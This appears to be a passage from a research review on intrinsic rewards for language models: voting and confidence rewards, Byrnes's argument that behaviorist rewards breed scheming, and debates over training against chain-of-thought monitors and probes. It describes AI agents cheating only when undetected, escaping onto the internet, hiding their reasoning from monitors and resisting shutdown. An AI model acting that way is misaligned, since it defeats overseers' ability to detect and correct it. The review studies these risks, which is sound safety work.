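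*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo model that was reading strings of random tokens instead of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. This suggests that the prompt can bring out a useful way of working, and that random updates can sometimes reinforce it, even when neither the question nor the reward contains anything to learn.

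Zuo and colleagues' gain of 36.7 points came from the same Qwen model on the same test. Voting can't be credited with all of that gain, but subtracting the 21.4 points would be wrong because the experiments used different settings. Their gains of 15.1 points for Llama and 10.2 for Mistral are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues also trained with random rewards in their own setup, and the model collapsed, so the self-certainty reward contributed something there. Without such a comparison, a higher score on an old test is weak evidence of the reward's quality.

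### Being choosier about feedback

Several groups have tried to prevent collapse by using only part of the feedback. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) trains the model towards an answer only if that answer wins by a clear margin, and also identifies answers to avoid. In the two-question example, a program that required 55% agreement would train on the first question and skip the second, which would raise average accuracy from 45% to 65%. But a wrong answer that the model gives 70% of the time would still pass.

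Counting the votes differently can recover some of the information that a simple majority discards, such as how close the vote was. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the majority reward can't contain more information about correctness than the answers do, a case of the data processing inequality from the section on imagined outcomes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the errors that come from taking too few votes. If a model is right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote of three picks the right answer only 65% of the time. More votes would raise that percentage, but on the 30% question they would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

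Lu and colleagues designed selective internal feedback to make confidence harder to inflate. An answer can have a high average certainty because a few of its tokens have extremely high certainty. Their program sorts the tokens in each answer from most to least certain and averages the certainty within each of ten windows spread along the ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers. Suppose one answer scores 100 in its top window and 10 in the other nine, while another scores 12 in all ten. The first has the higher average, 19 to 12, but the second beats it because it scores higher in nine windows. The program also ignores very short answers.

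These are the average scores on 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Voting | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Self-certainty | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Selective feedback | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Answer key | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

The figures for voting and self-certainty come from the point in training where the model did best on held-out problems, so choosing that point required the correct answers. The figures for selective feedback come from the end of training. Not needing answers to decide when to stop is a real advantage for a method meant to work without them.

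Both Qwen models scored higher with selective feedback than with the answer key. A model's confidence can't be better than an answer key at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the extra points must come from something else, perhaps a change in how the models set out their reasoning. The experiments used only small models and a modest set of problems. They show that selective feedback delays the decline, but not whether it would prevent one in longer training.

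Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, combine internal and external reward. Their agents carry out long tasks in text, such as finding and heating an object in a simulated house. Before each action, the agent writes a short note on how the task is going. The program turns a positive note into 0.1, a neutral one into 0 and a negative one into −0.1, and adds them to the reward for the task:

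R = task reward + λ × (sum of the rewards for notes)

With λ = 1, an agent that wrote 12 positive notes and achieved nothing would earn 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task. The bonus for notes isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. λ therefore stays at zero for the first 40 updates, when the notes are least reliable. It rises to 1 over the next ten, stays there until the 70th, and returns to zero by the 80th, so that only the task reward counts at the end.

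In the simulated house, Qwen3-4B completed 86.7% of tasks after training on the task reward alone. Adding unrewarded notes raised this to 91.4%, and rewarding the notes raised it to 96.9%. So nearly half of the gain came from the agent pausing to assess its progress, and the rest came from the internal reward. The simulator still checked whether each task was complete, so the experiment shows that self-assessment can supplement external feedback but doesn't test whether it can replace it.

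### Setting problems a computer can check

A model can train without human-written problems or solutions and still have its answers checked reliably. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system described by He and colleagues, a model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them. The computer runs the code to find the correct result, and this is the only source of reward.

Suppose the model writes a program that doubles a number and adds 3, then predicts its output for 7. If it answers 16 nine times out of ten, rewarding its most common answer would train it to say 16. Running the program instead gives the correct answer, 17, and the model learns from that result however confident it was in 16.

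R-Zero, another 2025 system, also has one model set problems and another solve them, but it has no outside checker. It rewards the setter for problems on which the solver is about 50% sure, much like the self-set goals of medium difficulty described earlier. It rewards the solver for matching the majority vote among the solver's own answers. If the solver is consistently wrong about a type of problem, nothing in the system can detect the error.

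He and colleagues expect checkable problems to support longer training, because a computer can run code or check a proof with the same accuracy however much the model improves. This feedback is still external, even though it comes from a machine. It also covers only the solution, not whether the problem was worth solving, so a model that sets its own problems could keep writing correct but pointless programs, such as ones that double numbers.

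*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to voting, using evidence from an outside tool to overturn answers that are popular but wrong. This would correct the result on the second question in the worked example, if a suitable tool exists.

### New ability or more consistent answers?

A theory by He and colleagues implies that internal feedback only sharpens what a model already tends to do. They tested this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Zuo and colleagues' results also suggest this. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, using voting to set the reward,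 and its score rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

If sharpening were the whole story, though, training by vote could at best make every single answer as good as the original model's majority vote. In the worked example, that limit is 50%. Zuo and colleagues' models went well past it. On problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% with single answers after training. The original model reached only 50.8% even with 1,024 votes per question. (He and colleagues, who report the comparison, label it AIME 2024, but the trained scores match the AMC results in *TTRL*.)

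The limit assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the others. He and colleagues showed that it does. They trained a model separately on six problems where its most confident answer was usually wrong, and afterwards it correctly solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. In the worked example, practice on the first question might teach the model to finish its calculations before answering. If that habit raised its accuracy on the second question from 30% to 55%, the right answer would become its most common one, and further voting would then help instead of doing harm.

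Scores from repeated attempts can help tell these accounts apart. Suppose a model gets eight tries at each question and needs to be right only once. Before training, the model in the worked example would succeed on the second question 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. After pure sharpening, it would never succeed on that question, and its average over the two questions would drop from 97% to 50%. Lu and colleagues measured success within eight tries for two small models that trained on seven tests with selective feedback. It rose on every test, so the models weren't merely repeating their most common answers more often.

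Solving a problem that the original model failed eight times doesn't establish a new ability. A model can fail that often on a problem it is able to solve because it rambles or never states a final answer, and Zuo and colleagues found that training cut the average length of a small model's answers to the easiest problems from 2,339 tokens to 624. A stronger test would give the original model hundreds of tries. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries, so if the original never solved a problem that the trained model solves regularly, that would be good evidence of a new ability. The problems would have to be newer than the model, to rule out memory, and couldn't be multiple choice with four options, because a model can guess the right one.

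The evidence so far suggests that internal feedback can do more than make a model's answers more consistent. It can get the model to use a skill on problems where it previously didn't, and in mathematics this can produce correct answers the model rarely or never gave before. But it can't supply a fact that the model has no evidence about.

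## Should an AI be rewarded for what it thinks as well as for what it does?

A language model that learns from an answer key is rewarded only for what it writes, while one that learns from its own confidence is rewarded for something that happens inside it. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, argues that if people reward powerful AI systems only for what they visibly do, the systems will learn to deceive them.

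Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. The name comes from the school of psychology that studied behaviour and ignored thoughts. A game score is behaviorist, and so is the usual reward for training chatbots on human preferences, because the scoring model receives only the chatbot's text. A non-behaviorist reward function also depends on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes gives curiosity as an example, since the same room gives less reward to an agent that has learned to predict it.

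Whether a reward is behaviorist is a separate question from whether it is intrinsic. When a language model learns from a majority vote among its own answers, the reward is intrinsic, but it is also behaviorist because it depends only on what the model writes. A reward for self-certainty is intrinsic but not behaviorist, because it depends on the probabilities from which the model picks its words.

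### Learning not to get caught

Suppose an agent has 100 chances to cheat. It gets a reward of 1 each time it cheats undetected, −10 each time its supervisor catches it, and 0 each time it stays honest. The supervisor would catch it 90 times if it cheated at every chance.

| What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never cheats | 0 |
| Always cheats | −890 |
| Cheats only in the ten cases the supervisor would miss | 10 |

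A better supervisor who notices 99 cases reduces the last figure to 1, but selective cheating still scores highest. The supervisor meant to punish cheating, but the reward function penalizes only getting caught. Byrnes argues that an agent trained this way will learn to avoid getting caught, because that motive predicts its rewards more accurately than a dislike of cheating does.

Byrnes expects the motive to generalize badly. His main example is an AI in a laboratory that would like to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. The copy would help with almost any goal, since it could buy more computing power for an AI that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great scientific paper. Byrnes calls it scheming when an AI acts cooperative while looking for a chance to do something like this, even if the chance never comes.

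His argument has three main premises:

1. Supervisors will sometimes reward wrongdoing because they miss it.
2. The agent will learn when it can get away with breaking a rule, as well as learning the rule.
3. Getting away with small violations will make the agent want to commit large ones.

Byrnes's argument is mainly about "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet and which would learn and plan using methods similar to the brain's. He thinks it will also apply to language models if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning rather than on imitating human text.

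### How well the premises hold up

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that supervisors may not need to catch everything. If AI assistants help with the supervision, they only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. In the example above, an agent that can't tell which ten cases the supervisor will miss loses an average of 8.9 each time it cheats, so it learns to be honest.

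Byrnes conceded that capable assistants might keep an agent from going far wrong, but replied that his argument is about what the agent would do if it were sure of getting away with it. The concession still seems to weaken his argument more than he acknowledged. If an agent has never been able to predict its supervisor's mistakes, its training hasn't rewarded it for exploiting them, so it is less clear why it would want to.

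Another objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", so an agent might learn the simpler version. Byrnes answers that existing programs easily learn exceptions. In Pac-Man, an agent can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. This is a good answer when the agent gets evidence of the exception, which again depends on how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are.

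Supervisors could also set traps by giving the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes compares the agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and suffered for it. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards dead, the prisoner will still leave, because he has learned which escapes fail but still wants to be free. But the comparison assumes part of what Byrnes needs to show. The prisoner wanted freedom before he was imprisoned, whereas the agent's wish to break rules is supposed to come from its training. If the traps start early and catch nearly every attempt, that wish might not develop.

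An agent with good motives might also protect them. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. An agent might likewise refuse to cheat even once, so that it doesn't come to want to cheat. This would work only if the agent already had good motives when it became able to plan ahead, and if it recognised the first step towards cheating. Byrnes thinks it would often miss that step, because there is no sharp line between flattery and manipulation, or between failing to mention a minor problem and covering up a major one.

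The step from small violations to large ones is the most speculative. Shah argues that training reinforces a power grab only if the grab yields a benefit within the period the reward covers, which is currently short. Byrnes replies that people's plans don't have this limit, and gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. He also compares the agent to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and decides he would like to go to outer space. Both examples show that desires can extend far beyond the experiences that produced them, but most don't, and many people who exceed the speed limit have no desire to rob a bank.

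Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is one way to keep an agent's plans short. An overseer rewards each step according to how promising it looks, and the agent gets no reward for what happens later. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a scheme that would succeed next year, unless the overseer approves of the individual steps. Byrnes mainly objects that MONA would make the agent less capable. Another commenter expects companies to train on longer and longer tasks anyway, because those are the most valuable.

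Current systems provide limited evidence. Byrnes acknowledges that chatbots trained on human preferences show no sign of wanting to escape and launch coups, which he attributes to how little of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. He adds that models trained more heavily on checkable tasks have lied and cheated. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes early signs of models acting as if they wanted reward for its own sake. The mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that such reward-seeking becomes more likely as training covers more varied tasks. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one task may fail in the next, while working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them.

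None of this settles the matter, because Byrnes is worried about cheating that researchers can't see. He says companies know how to train away obvious lies. A successful schemer would behave just like an honest model until it had a safe opportunity to cheat, so researchers can't tell the two apart by their good behaviour.

Byrnes's argument against rewarding behaviour alone may also apply to rewarding thoughts. As one commenter pointed out, a reward that depends on thoughts also relies on an imperfect detector, and an agent could learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees, saying that the argument applies to some non-behaviorist rewards, including curiosity, and that he hasn't fully explained why it might not apply to others. His case against rewarding behaviour alone is therefore stronger than his case for any particular alternative. He hopes an alternative exists because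 most people don't seem to treat morality as a matter of not getting caught.

### Reward for a thought

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that people can receive reward just by thinking. Someone might puzzle for an hour over a remark and then realise it was a compliment. She feels good at that moment, though nothing has happened outside her head.

He explains how this could work using spiders. Evolution could build a circuit that responds to the sight of a big spider with a negative reward, say −1, but not one that senses a spider hidden behind the sofa. Someone who suspects the spider is there might dislike the idea at first, because it resembles seeing one. Suppose her value function assigns the suspicion −0.6. Each time she has the suspicion and sees no spider, her reward is zero. If she corrects her estimate by half the error each time, it goes to −0.3, then −0.15, and soon she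 is happy to sit on the sofa. In the extreme case, she could see a spider and feel better by closing her eyes.

Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids this by generalizing before it issues the reward. A detector, trained on encounters with real spiders, uses the person's thoughts to predict whether the innate spider circuit is about to respond. Suspecting a spider involves many of the same ideas as seeing one, so it also sets off the detector, but more weakly, and this produces an actual reward of −0.6. Because the suspicion brings this reward every time, learning leaves the value function unchanged.

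That only moves the problem back a step if the detector keeps learning, because it will notice that suspicions often come without a visible spider. For the reaction to last, the detector must stop learning when there is no spider in view:

| Times she has suspected a spider | Reward if the detector keeps learning | Reward if its learning pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
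| 3 | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −0.6 |

If she looks behind the sofa and finds nothing, she stops suspecting a spider, and the negative reward stops too. She doesn't have to unlearn her dislike of hidden spiders to feel better.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes discusses pausing the updates to an agent's desires. If the updates never stop, the agent's motives may come to fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits every mistake in the function. Pausing the updates can prevent this, but the agent's desires may then depend on the order of its experiences and extend to new situations in ways nobody intended.

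### Sympathy and pride

Byrnes thinks sympathy works like the fear of hidden spiders. People react innately to a distressed friend in front of them. A detector trained on such encounters also responds to the thought of a friend in distress, so bad news about a friend on another continent can hurt straight away, even if the friend never finds out that anyone cared.

This would explain why many people refuse to do harm in secret. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, without anyone ever knowing. He would refuse to press it. An agent with a behaviorist reward function might have learned that undetected harm brings reward, but a person who feels sympathy gets a negative reward from the thought of what the button does.

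If a reward depends on an agent's thoughts, the agent can get it by changing those thoughts without changing the situation they are about. Someone upset by a beggar's suffering can feel better by helping him, but she can also look away, decide that he is to blame or persuade herself that he is fine. Byrnes says it is surprising that anyone pays attention to suffering at all. People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as a teddy bear left out in the rain.

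Byrnes suggests that people keep paying attention partly because of what he calls approval reward, the pleasure of having people they admire think well of them. They can get a weaker version of it immediately by imagining how they would look to those people. A woman whose friends like baggy jeans, for example, can enjoy their approval when she puts on a pair alone. Byrnes thinks this imagined approval is much of what we call pride, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people turned their attention to it 10,000 times a day.

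Pride would then be a clear case of people producing their own reward, but by a standard they learned from others. This might also explain why the student in an earlier section can't feel proud of a chapter she hasn't read. She knows she hasn't read it, and the friends she imagines admiring her would be less impressed if they knew too.

### What is still a hypothesis

Few dispute that people feel pleasure and distress at things they only think about. Byrnes's explanation is much less certain. He locates the circuit behind sympathy and approval in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain, but describes its groups of neurons as hypothesized.

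The delayed compliment also has a simpler explanation. Someone who realises that a remark was a compliment now expects better things from the person who made it, and that rise in expected reward is enough to produce a positive prediction error, as it was for the agent in the corridor. The study of imagined meetings is ambiguous in the same way, since activity in the ventral striatum could reflect learned expectations rather than a new reward.

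If learned expectation were the only source of reward, reactions to a thought should fade when nothing ever follows from it, whereas they should last if a detector supplies the reward and its learning pauses. People can care for years about strangers they will never meet, which favours Byrnes's explanation. But they also talk about these strangers with friends, who may approve of their concern and so reinforce it.

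Fears are harder for him to explain. Animals usually stop fearing a signal once it has repeatedly failed to predict harm, and therapists can treat some phobias by having patients repeatedly imagine what they fear. Either the pause is only partial, or a different system changes the reaction.

To test this directly, researchers would need to find the detector cells, which respond to both the presence and the thought of another animal, and show that their connections change mainly when the other animal is really there. It would strongly support the theory if blocking the pause made the reaction to absent companions fade. If the connections changed just as easily when the animal was only thought of, this part of the theory would be wrong.

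### Teaching a model to hide its thoughts

Even if evolution made such rewards work, engineers who copy them may do more harm than good. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), also by Byrnes, begins with two well-known warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique".

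Suppose a model plans to cheat on ten tasks out of 100, and a detector recognises nine of the ten plans. If its developers use the detector only to monitor the model, they will find out that it cheats. If they penalise the model whenever the detector flags a plan, the nine recognisable plans may disappear while the tenth remains. The detector would then flag nothing. If the hidden way of planning earns reward, it may also become more common, and the developers will no longer be able to detect it.

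The dispute matters in practice for the chain of thought, the working a language model writes out before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text may reveal an intention to misbehave that training has taught the model to keep out of its final answer. An automated monitor can read the text and block the planned action or ask a person to review it. But this only helps if the model keeps writing down what it intends to do.

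OpenAI therefore aims to keep the chain of thought away from the automated graders that help set rewards during reinforcement learning, but it has disclosed that graders saw this text during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI looked for signs that the mistake had made the models harder to monitor, and its analysis was reassuring. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with that analysis.

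Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays readable, since training on answers alone could still change how the model reasons. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor, but this may not hold as training grows. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In the later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it evaluates how easy its models are to monitor both during training and before release.

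### The case for using thoughts in training

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, defended research on the forbidden technique of training on what happens inside a model. He argues that some things developers care about are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew somebody was watching. He also points out that all training optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. If training on behaviour is acceptable, he sees no fundamental reason to rule out training on internals, though experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

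Much depends on how the training uses the detector. Nanda discusses probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and score, for example, how deceptive the model seems. The training algorithm can work backwards through the probe to calculate exactly which changes would lower the score. The same calculation also finds the quickest way to fool the probe. Alternatively, developers can add the score to the reward, so that the model can discover what the probe misses only by trial and error. Nanda doesn't know how much harder this makes it to fool the probe. One commenter thought this method might be worse, because a model that learns by trial and error to fool one probe may learn to fool others too.

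Training a new probe every hundred steps would keep the model from simply learning to evade one fixed probe, but Nanda worries that it would also push the model towards having thoughts that no probe can read. With a fixed probe, developers may still be able to train a new one afterwards and detect the thoughts that the fixed one missed.

Nanda's critics want to use these tools only for testing, as Ashok and colleagues did with the 500 Game Boy tasks that checked what their agent had learned. If developers train directly on a model's thoughts and then stop seeing bad ones, they have no independent way to tell whether the model improved or learned to hide them. Nanda replies that different tools may fail independently, so a model that fools one kind of probe may not fool another. He also says nobody has yet built a lie detector for language models that he trusts.

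Both sides could be right about different cases. If developers hold back a detector they have good reason to think is independent, they can train on another and use the first to check the result. Without one, they can't tell whether the training worked or taught the model to hide what the detector looks for. The company Goodfire has already made such training a long-term aim. Its statement of the plan, *Intentional design*, describes using these tools to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and then changing what it learns. This might help developers prevent a bad habit from forming, but only if they correctly understand the parts of the model they are changing.

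### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes accepts the warnings as they apply to today's language models, unless researchers someday understand the models well enough to detect any bad thoughts. He gives a qualified defence of a different design. In his account of the brain, beliefs and desires are separate learning systems. Beliefs change to predict the world better, while desires assign a value to each thought or plan and change in response to reward.

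Suppose a detector reads an agent's beliefs and penalises it for planning to deceive someone. The penalty makes the plan less attractive, but it doesn't directly change the beliefs the detector reads. The agent would still represent deception the same way, because it needs accurate beliefs to predict what will happen. In a language model, by contrast, the same training can change both how the model tends to behave and how it represents its behaviour.

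Byrnes soon added a correction. Suppose the agent already knows two ways to deceive, one of which sets off the detector. Deceiving someone earns 1 and the detector subtracts 5, so the detectable plan is worth −4 and the undetectable plan 1. Nothing in the design creates the undetectable plan, but if the agent tries it by chance, the reward makes the agent more likely to use it again. A partly hidden plan might also earn a little reward and gradually lead the agent to a better-hidden one.

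This is much like Byrnes's own argument against behaviorist rewards, except that the supervisor now misses thoughts instead of actions. Separating beliefs from desires removes one way for an agent to learn to hide its thoughts, but the agent can still learn from the detector's mistakes. Byrnes says the approach may not work at all and argues only that it is worth studying. One commenter suggested applying such rewards only to the parts of a language model responsible for its desires, though nobody knows whether a model has such parts.

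This design doesn't seem to fully protect people either. Someone who avoids thinking about a beggar still knows that he is suffering. Her beliefs are accurate, but she has learned to keep them from triggering her sympathy.

### Drives that compete with the task

Some rewards for thoughts are unrelated to morality. A curiosity bonus, for example, depends on an agent's predictions. Byrnes says in a footnote that curiosity makes AI systems harder to align with what people want. The agent's learning algorithm treats the bonus like any other reward, so it can draw the agent away from its task.

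For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each piece of litter and finds a piece every ten steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. If a busy street provides a curiosity bonus of 0.25 per step, the robot earns more by watching the traffic. Cutting the bonus to 0.05 fixes this, but the smaller bonus may not be enough to make the robot look for litter in new places. The potential-based methods described earlier can stop a bonus from changing which policy is best, provided there is a task reward.

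Empowerment could cause more serious trouble. A robot has none once someone switches it off, so rewarding empowerment gives it a reason to resist being switched off. A reward for collecting litter might do the same, because the robot can't collect litter while it is off. But that reason disappears once the litter has gone, while a robot rewarded for empowerment would still be rewarded for keeping its options open.

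Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often write reward functions that mix what they ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Exploring is usually a means to something else, but an agent rewarded for exploring has a reason to do it even when it no longer helps.

A designer can remove the curiosity bonus at the end of training. If the agent also stops learning then, it may keep habits it learned from the bonus, though some further training on the task alone could weaken them. The decision is harder for an agent that keeps learning after its release, because it may still need curiosity to cope with new situations.

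Contributors to online AI safety forums have argued that advanced agents may come to value intrinsic rewards more than extrinsic ones. One possible reason is that an agent can collect intrinsic reward wherever it goes, while the task's reward may be rare or stop when training ends. Whether this happens depends on the size of the rewards and on whether the agent's motives continue to follow them. Sorg and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents need intrinsic rewards less as they get better at planning. If so, designers could reduce these rewards as agents become more capable, which is when an unwanted drive would be most dangerous.

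People's own rewards may not be a safe guide for AI either. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers whether AI systems should promote whatever human reward functions favour. He finds some reason to think such systems would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because psychologists don't yet understand human reward well enough. Byrnes's account of sympathy shows what could go wrong. Sympathy alone, he points out, would give someone a reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. He thinks most people wouldn't do this mainly because they also care what others would think of them.
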